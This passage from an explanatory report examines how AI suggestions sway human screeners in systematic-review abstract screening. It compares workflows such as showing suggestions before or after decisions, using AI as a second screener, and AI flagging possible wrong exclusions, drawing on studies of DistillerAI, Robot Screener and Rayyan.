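None of these surveys included a question about whether a thumbs-down makes Rayyan's users more willing to exclude a record, and there appears to be no published interview study on this either. Users' answers could show whether they look at the ratings before they read, or sort by them and skim the end of the list. The answers would be less useful for measuring influence, because screeners who see a rating beside an abstract don't know what they would have decided without it. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* avoids this problem by using a control group.

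Trust ratings also do not distinguish between suggestions to include and suggestions to exclude. Two screeners could both truthfully rate their trust in the tool at 78 even if one defers mostly to exclusion suggestions and the other mostly to inclusion suggestions, although the first would lose more relevant records. A low rating would not show that a screener resists the tool either, as the Norwegian test of RobotReviewer illustrated.

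## Workflows that protect the screener's own judgement

A team can show an AI's suggestions to the screener before or after the screener decides, count them as a separate vote, or use them to check finished work. This choice determines whose decisions the suggestions can influence and whether anyone can later find out what people thought without them. The table applies these four arrangements to the earlier example of 1,000 records, in which one screener and the AI disagree on 258.

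| Arrangement | Abstracts that people read | Whom the AI can influence |
|---|---|---|
| The screener sees the cue before deciding | 1,000 | The screener, on every record |
| The screener decides, then sees the cue | 1,000, plus 258 second looks | The same screener, on disagreements |
| The AI votes separately and another person resolves conflicts | 1,000, plus 258 by the other person | The person resolving conflicts |
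| The AI flags exclusions that look mistaken | 1,000, plus 178 second looks | The person rechecking |

Two people screening independently without AI would read 2,000 abstracts and then resolve their own conflicts.

### Seeing the cue first

Many tools show the AI's suggestion before the screener decides, unless the team changes a setting. In Nested Knowledge, for example, every user sees a record's probability of inclusion on the screening page until someone selects "Hide Probabilities", according to the platform's guide *Using and Interpreting the Screening Model*.

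This arrangement gives screeners the most opportunity to defer to the AI, because its suggestions can affect all 1,000 decisions and nobody records what the screener would have decided alone. The Utrecht experiments are direct evidence that such suggestions do affect screeners' decisions. The arrangement's appeal is speed, since clinicians in the LEADS pilot worked faster with the AI's assessments.

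### Deciding first

A screener who decides before seeing the AI's suggestion can still defer to it afterwards, as people did in most disagreements with unanimous AI advisers in *More Isn't Always Better*. But the team then has a record of the first decision, so it can count switches separately for inclusion and exclusion suggestions and ask a colleague to check every inclusion that became an exclusion.

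It is better to reveal the AI's suggestions after a whole batch of records than after each one. A screener who sees the AI's suggestion straight after every decision soon learns its patterns and may begin to anticipate them. With a batch, the screener also needs to revisit only the disagreements.

In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) compared the decisions of people and language models that had separately screened more than 1,000 papers from six software engineering reviews. They then studied each disagreement together with the models' reasons. Their counts add up to 108 disagreements. They attributed five to human error, meaning that a person revised the decision after a model's reasons pointed to something the person had overlooked. Four of the five were wrong exclusions, and the evidence on the fifth was inconclusive.

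One of the four came from the 137 papers on time pressure in the AISysRev trial. Both experts had missed a paper mainly about time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and both models had suggested including it.

People therefore switched to a model's decision in fewer than 5% of disagreements. They did so four or five times in the roughly 60 cases where the model's decision was to include, and at most once in the 45 or so where it was to exclude. These numbers are too small to show that people switch more readily in one direction than the other. The rate is also probably lower than in ordinary screening, because the people were experts on their topics, were studying why models fail, and treated the human consensus as the reference.

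The models' reasons were useful even when the verdicts were wrong. One model often gave a correct reason but drew the wrong conclusion from it, apparently because it mishandled an exclusion criterion containing the word "not". A model rejected a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not classify the company as part of the software industry. In the time-pressure review, the models wrongly excluded four papers because they required both inclusion criteria to be met when either was enough. Mäntylä and colleagues found that fault by comparing decisions, and then had the models judge each criterion separately. If screeners had seen the verdicts first, the fault could have swayed all of them towards the same wrong exclusions.

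### DistillerAI as the second screener

When the AI screens abstracts separately, the human screener never sees its suggestions, but the person who resolves conflicts may. Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues tested this arrangement with five teams of professional reviewers in *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* (2019). Each team screened the same 2,472 abstracts on treatments for depression, including those of 42 trials from a published review.

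In each team, two people first screened 300 abstracts to train DistillerAI, a prediction tool within a commercial screening platform. One person then screened the other 2,172 abstracts without seeing the tool's predictions. Those predictions counted as the second screening decision, and another person resolved conflicts.

| Method | Relevant records kept | Irrelevant records dropped |
|---|---|---|
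| DistillerAI alone | 14% | 98% |
| One person alone | 78% | 94% |
| One person and DistillerAI, with conflicts resolved | 78% | 95% |

The tool did not improve sensitivity, although it agreed with the screeners on about 92% of abstracts. Most of that agreement was on irrelevant records, which both the tool and the screeners usually excluded.

It is unclear from the description of the method whether the person resolving a conflict knew which vote was DistillerAI's. Even with the names hidden, that person could usually have guessed. On average, the screeners kept about 152 of the 2,172 abstracts, DistillerAI kept about 43, and they disagreed on about 174, so in roughly four in five conflicts the human vote must have been to include the abstract and DistillerAI's to exclude it.

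The results also allow a rough estimate of how often the resolvers deferred to DistillerAI. If the screeners' and the tool's mistakes were unrelated, then for about 67% of the relevant records, the screener voted to include and DistillerAI then voted to exclude. If the resolvers had sided with DistillerAI on 30% of these, the combined sensitivity would have fallen to about 60%. It stayed at 78%, so they must have upheld at least 95% of the screeners' correct inclusions.

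This suggests that experienced reviewers can resist wrong exclusion suggestions when they settle conflicts. But DistillerAI was so inaccurate that they had many chances to notice its mistakes. A tool that finds 90% of relevant records would cause far fewer of these conflicts, and reviewers might trust it more.

Each team needed about 2,950 readings, including those for the 300 abstracts that two people read and for the conflicts. Two people reading everything would have needed 4,944, so the arrangement saved about 40%. But letting one person screen the other 2,172 abstracts alone would have saved another 174 readings and missed the same number of relevant records as the arrangement did.

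### Robot Screener and the person who settles conflicts

Kallmes, Thurnham and colleagues (2025), who work for Nested Knowledge, describe the company's Robot Screener in *Human‐in‐the‐Loop Artificial Intelligence System for Systematic Literature Review*. The model makes the second screening decision in the company's software. It needs at least 50 human decisions, including 10 inclusions, before it can start. Once one person has judged a record, the adjudicator, who resolves conflicts, sees Robot Screener's decision and can adopt or override it.

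The adjudicator will usually know which vote came from the AI. In its instructions for full-text conflicts, Nested Knowledge explains that reviewers' names appear beside their decisions by default, and suggests a "Blind Adjudication" setting to reduce bias. The first screener's vote may not be independent of the AI's either, because Robot Screener's votes come from the same model as the inclusion probabilities on the screening page. If a team leaves those probabilities visible, they can influence the screener's decision.

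In a test on 19 reviews, Robot Screener found 97.1% of relevant records and the human screeners found 94.4%. Only 47.3% of the records that Robot Screener kept were relevant, compared with 86.4% of those the human screeners kept. In an external test on six reviews, Robot Screener found 82% of relevant records and pairs of experts found 75%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Robot Screener errs towards inclusion, whereas DistillerAI erred towards exclusion, so the adjudicator has to guard against a different mistake with each tool. If the human screener and Robot Screener missed relevant records independently in the larger test, only about one in 20 of the records that Robot Screener included and the human excluded would have been relevant. An adjudicator who has rejected many such records in a row may also reject a relevant one.

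The larger test may make the tool look more accurate than it is. The correct answers apparently came from the final decisions of reviews that had used Robot Screener, so any of its errors that people accepted would count as correct, as in the Norwegian test of RobotReviewer. According to Nested Knowledge, the model also trains on adjudicated decisions, so an adjudicator who accepts a wrong suggestion trains the model to repeat the mistake.

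Kallmes and colleagues cite time savings of 46% in a simulation and 50% in practice, about the most that a team could save by replacing one of two readers. Nested Knowledge's *The Data Is in* argues that checking every disagreement ensures "human oversight of every AI decision". A person reads every record, but nobody rechecks a relevant record that both the person and the AI excluded. The company's own documentation, *Screening Model & Robot Screener*, warns that using the model as a second reviewer "increases reliance on automated predictions".

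A Cochrane project may provide better evidence on these workflows. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to compare semi-automated and fully automated screening with ordinary human screening, but reports no results. According to Gartlehner's presentation, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, the project will cover 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, assign AI tools at random, and measure the total time needed to reach a verified result. It will drop a screening tool if its estimated sensitivity is below 80%, or if even the upper end of the 95% interval is below 95%.

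Nested Knowledge is one of the first two tools, and Gartlehner discloses that one of his employers, RTI International, has invested in the company. The project compares whole workflows, so it could measure how much screeners defer to the AI only if the software also recorded each person's first decision and what they had seen before making it.

### Flagging decisions that look mistaken

An AI can also check decisions that people have already made. Bannach-Brown, Przybyła and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Machine learning algorithms for systematic review*, using 5,749 records from a search for animal studies of depression. Two people had screened every record independently, and a third had settled their disagreements. As in EPPI Reviewer's Check Screening, a model scored each record without having been trained on the decision about that record.

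One experienced reviewer then rechecked the records, starting with those on which the score and the human decision differed most. The reviewer stopped after 75 records, when the original decision had been right five times in a row. The reviewer reversed 47 decisions, 36 of them wrong exclusions and 11 wrong inclusions. Recovering the wrongly excluded records raised the number of correct inclusions by about 5%. In a separate set of 1,251 records, the same method flagged ten decisions, eight of which were wrong exclusions.

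Dual independent screening had missed all of these, and finding them took very little reading. But the reviewer knew that every decision on the list conflicted with the model's prediction, and Bannach-Brown and colleagues do not mention including any unflagged records among the 75 for comparison. Some of the 47 reversals could therefore reflect deference to the model, although the reviewer did not accept every flag and upheld 28 of the original decisions.

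Deferring to the AI can do less harm if it flags only exclusions for rechecking. A rechecker who defers too easily then creates extra full-text reading but cannot lose a relevant study. If the AI also flags inclusions, the rechecker can remove studies that the first screener had correctly kept.

In the example of 1,000 records, the AI would flag about 178 of the screener's exclusions, including 6.75 of the 7.5 relevant records that the screener had dropped. A second person who was as accurate as the first, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the first person's, would recover 5.7 of those relevant records. Sensitivity would rise from 85% to 96.5%, and the review would include 17 more irrelevant records. If the second person also deferred to the AI on 30% of the flags they would otherwise have rejected, the review would gain another 0.3 of a relevant record and 46 more irrelevant ones.

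A full second screening would reach about 98% if the team kept every record that either reader wanted, but it would take 1,000 extra readings instead of 178. The real gain from flags would probably be smaller than in this example, because an abstract that misled the first reader may well mislead the second.

### The gap in Rayyan's Blind Mode

Rayyan computes its ratings from the whole team's decisions, even in Blind Mode, so those ratings can pass one screener's tendencies on to another who never sees that person's choices.

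Suppose a fast screener has decided on 200 records, including 20 interview studies, and has excluded all 20 because they misread the protocol. A slower colleague has decided on 40 other records. When someone computes the ratings, Rayyan associates words such as "interviews" with exclusion and puts a thumb down beside the remaining interview studies, ten of which are relevant.

Without the ratings, the fast screener would drop all ten relevant studies and the colleague would keep eight. The eight conflicts would expose the misreading. If the ratings lead the colleague to drop four of those eight, only four conflicts remain, and the review loses six relevant studies without a conflict, up from two. These numbers are invented for illustration, and Rayyan gives no estimate of the real effect.

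Rayyan does not learn from records on which two reviewers have made opposite decisions, but it still learns from the fast screener's other exclusions, including those of records the colleague has not judged. Leaving out conflicts could even make the problem worse, because whenever the colleague includes an interview study that the fast screener has excluded, Rayyan loses an example that would have corrected the pattern.

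When several people train one shared ASReview model, as Bergmann and colleagues describe, their decisions can also influence one another, but through the order of the records. Paperguide's *Title & Abstract Screening*, a guide to another tool, describes a blind review that hides colleagues' decisions but leaves the AI's evidence visible unless the team turns it off. In Rayyan, teams can prevent one screener's decisions from influencing the other's by computing ratings only after both have finished, but they then lose the help with prioritising.

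### What the guidelines ask for

RAISE is a collection of three guidance papers on responsible AI use in evidence synthesis. As Thomas and Hair summarise it in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, review teams remain responsible for the review and must show that AI will not compromise its rigour, report how they used AI, and keep human oversight. A team that uses AI for screening has to validate it within its own review. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has not agreed on how accurate a tool must be.

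Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish reviews, support RAISE in a joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025). Review authors must declare any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", including judgements about eligibility, so a suggestion shown as a thumb in Rayyan or a ticked box in EPPI Reviewer would count. The statement also suggests using AI as a second "reviewer" in rapid reviews, where one person often screens the abstracts alone.

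The statement calls for authors to report how they used the AI, validated it and verified its output. It does not specifically cover whether screeners saw the output before deciding, so even if a team reports the tool, version and validation correctly, readers may be unable to tell whether deference to the AI could have affected the decisions.

A training example by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, applies the RAISE framework to abstract screening. If the tool performs well enough, it may make the decisions, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise, it may make suggestions while the review authors decide. Though seemingly cautious, this gives the less accurate tool the role in which its mistakes can influence people. Such a tool would do less damage if its suggestions appeared only after the review authors had decided.

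Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, go into more detail about screening. They developed their guidelines from the literature and consultations with 21 researchers and information specialists. ARISMA has three levels:

- With low trust, the AI only ranks or labels records, and people screen them first.
- With moderate trust, it may recommend exclusions, but a person checks every one until the AI reaches a sensitivity target that the team set in advance.
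- In reviews with serious consequences, such as those behind guidelines, it may act as a second reviewer or help with prioritising. It may not exclude records alone without validation in the same field and an explicit justification.

The team measures the AI's sensitivity by comparing its decisions with people's "blinded or semi-blinded" decisions on a pilot set. The team must repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, the criteria or the mix of records changes, or people begin to override the AI more often.

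### Does a check help if the checker sees the label?

ARISMA calls for blinding in the pilot but not when people check the AI's exclusions. In the example, the AI suggests excluding 765 records, five of which are relevant. The table shows how many of the five a checker with 85% sensitivity would catch on average. The last column gives the average if the checker's misses and the AI's have a correlation of 0.4, the figure found earlier for two language models.

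| How often the checker gives way to the label | Caught, if mistakes are unrelated | Caught, if mistakes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 30% of the time | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% of the time | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always | 0 | 0 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, but they suggest that checking with the AI's label visible still helps unless the checker accepts every label, though it may help much less than the team expects. A checker who defers to the AI half the time and tends to make the same mistakes would read 765 abstracts to recover one relevant study.

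Deference could also hide the problem from the team. ARISMA treats a rising override rate as a warning, but a checker who accepts wrong exclusions keeps that rate low. A low rate could therefore mean that the AI is accurate or that the checker has stopped disagreeing with it.

Blinding matters even more in the pilot, because the pilot's result determines when checking can stop. Suppose the AI finds 45 of 50 relevant records, a sensitivity of 90%. If the people labelling the pilot set see the AI's verdicts and accept, on average, half of its five wrong exclusions, they will identify only 47.5 relevant records. The AI will then appear to have found 94.7% of them, just short of the 95% target that ARISMA gives as an example.

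Blinding the checker would also mean mixing in records that the AI suggests including, as in the antipsychotics review. The example has 235 of these, and people must read them anyway, so the total number of abstracts to read stays the same. But the checker then reads all 1,000 records without suggestions, which is the same as screening them with the AI as a separate second screener. A team that wants an independent check on every exclusion might as well choose that arrangement from the start.

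### Whether hiding cues wastes information

A screener who ignores informative evidence will make worse decisions than one who weighs it properly, so hiding AI suggestions can seem irrational. Hiding them may also slow screeners down.

A team can withhold the AI's suggestions until the screener has finished and still use them. The AI can then flag the 6.75 relevant records that the screener dropped, and the team can weigh the suggestions by a fixed rule, such as a second reading for every record that the AI would include. If the screener sees the suggestions first, their weight depends on that person's trust, tiredness and patience, and nobody can later separate the screener's judgement from the AI's suggestion.

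Screeners also don't know how informative the AI's suggestions are in their own review. Covidence tested a screening model whose average recall was 98%, but in some reviews it fell as low as 66%, and the company could not reliably predict which. If the model also excluded 80% of irrelevant records, a suggestion to exclude would divide the odds that a record is relevant by 40 at the average recall, but by only a little over 2 at the lowest. A screener who trusted the suggestions as much as the average recall justified would trust them far too much in the reviews where recall was lowest.

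The objection applies to a team that hides the cues and never consults them. Hiding the cues protects its screeners from the AI's mistakes but leaves all of their own uncorrected. The objection applies less strongly to time. Rechecking the flagged exclusions adds about 18% to one person's reading in the example, and a team with a tight deadline may not have time for that. It could recheck only the exclusions with the highest scores, as Bannach-Brown and colleagues did, but it would recover fewer of the missed studies.
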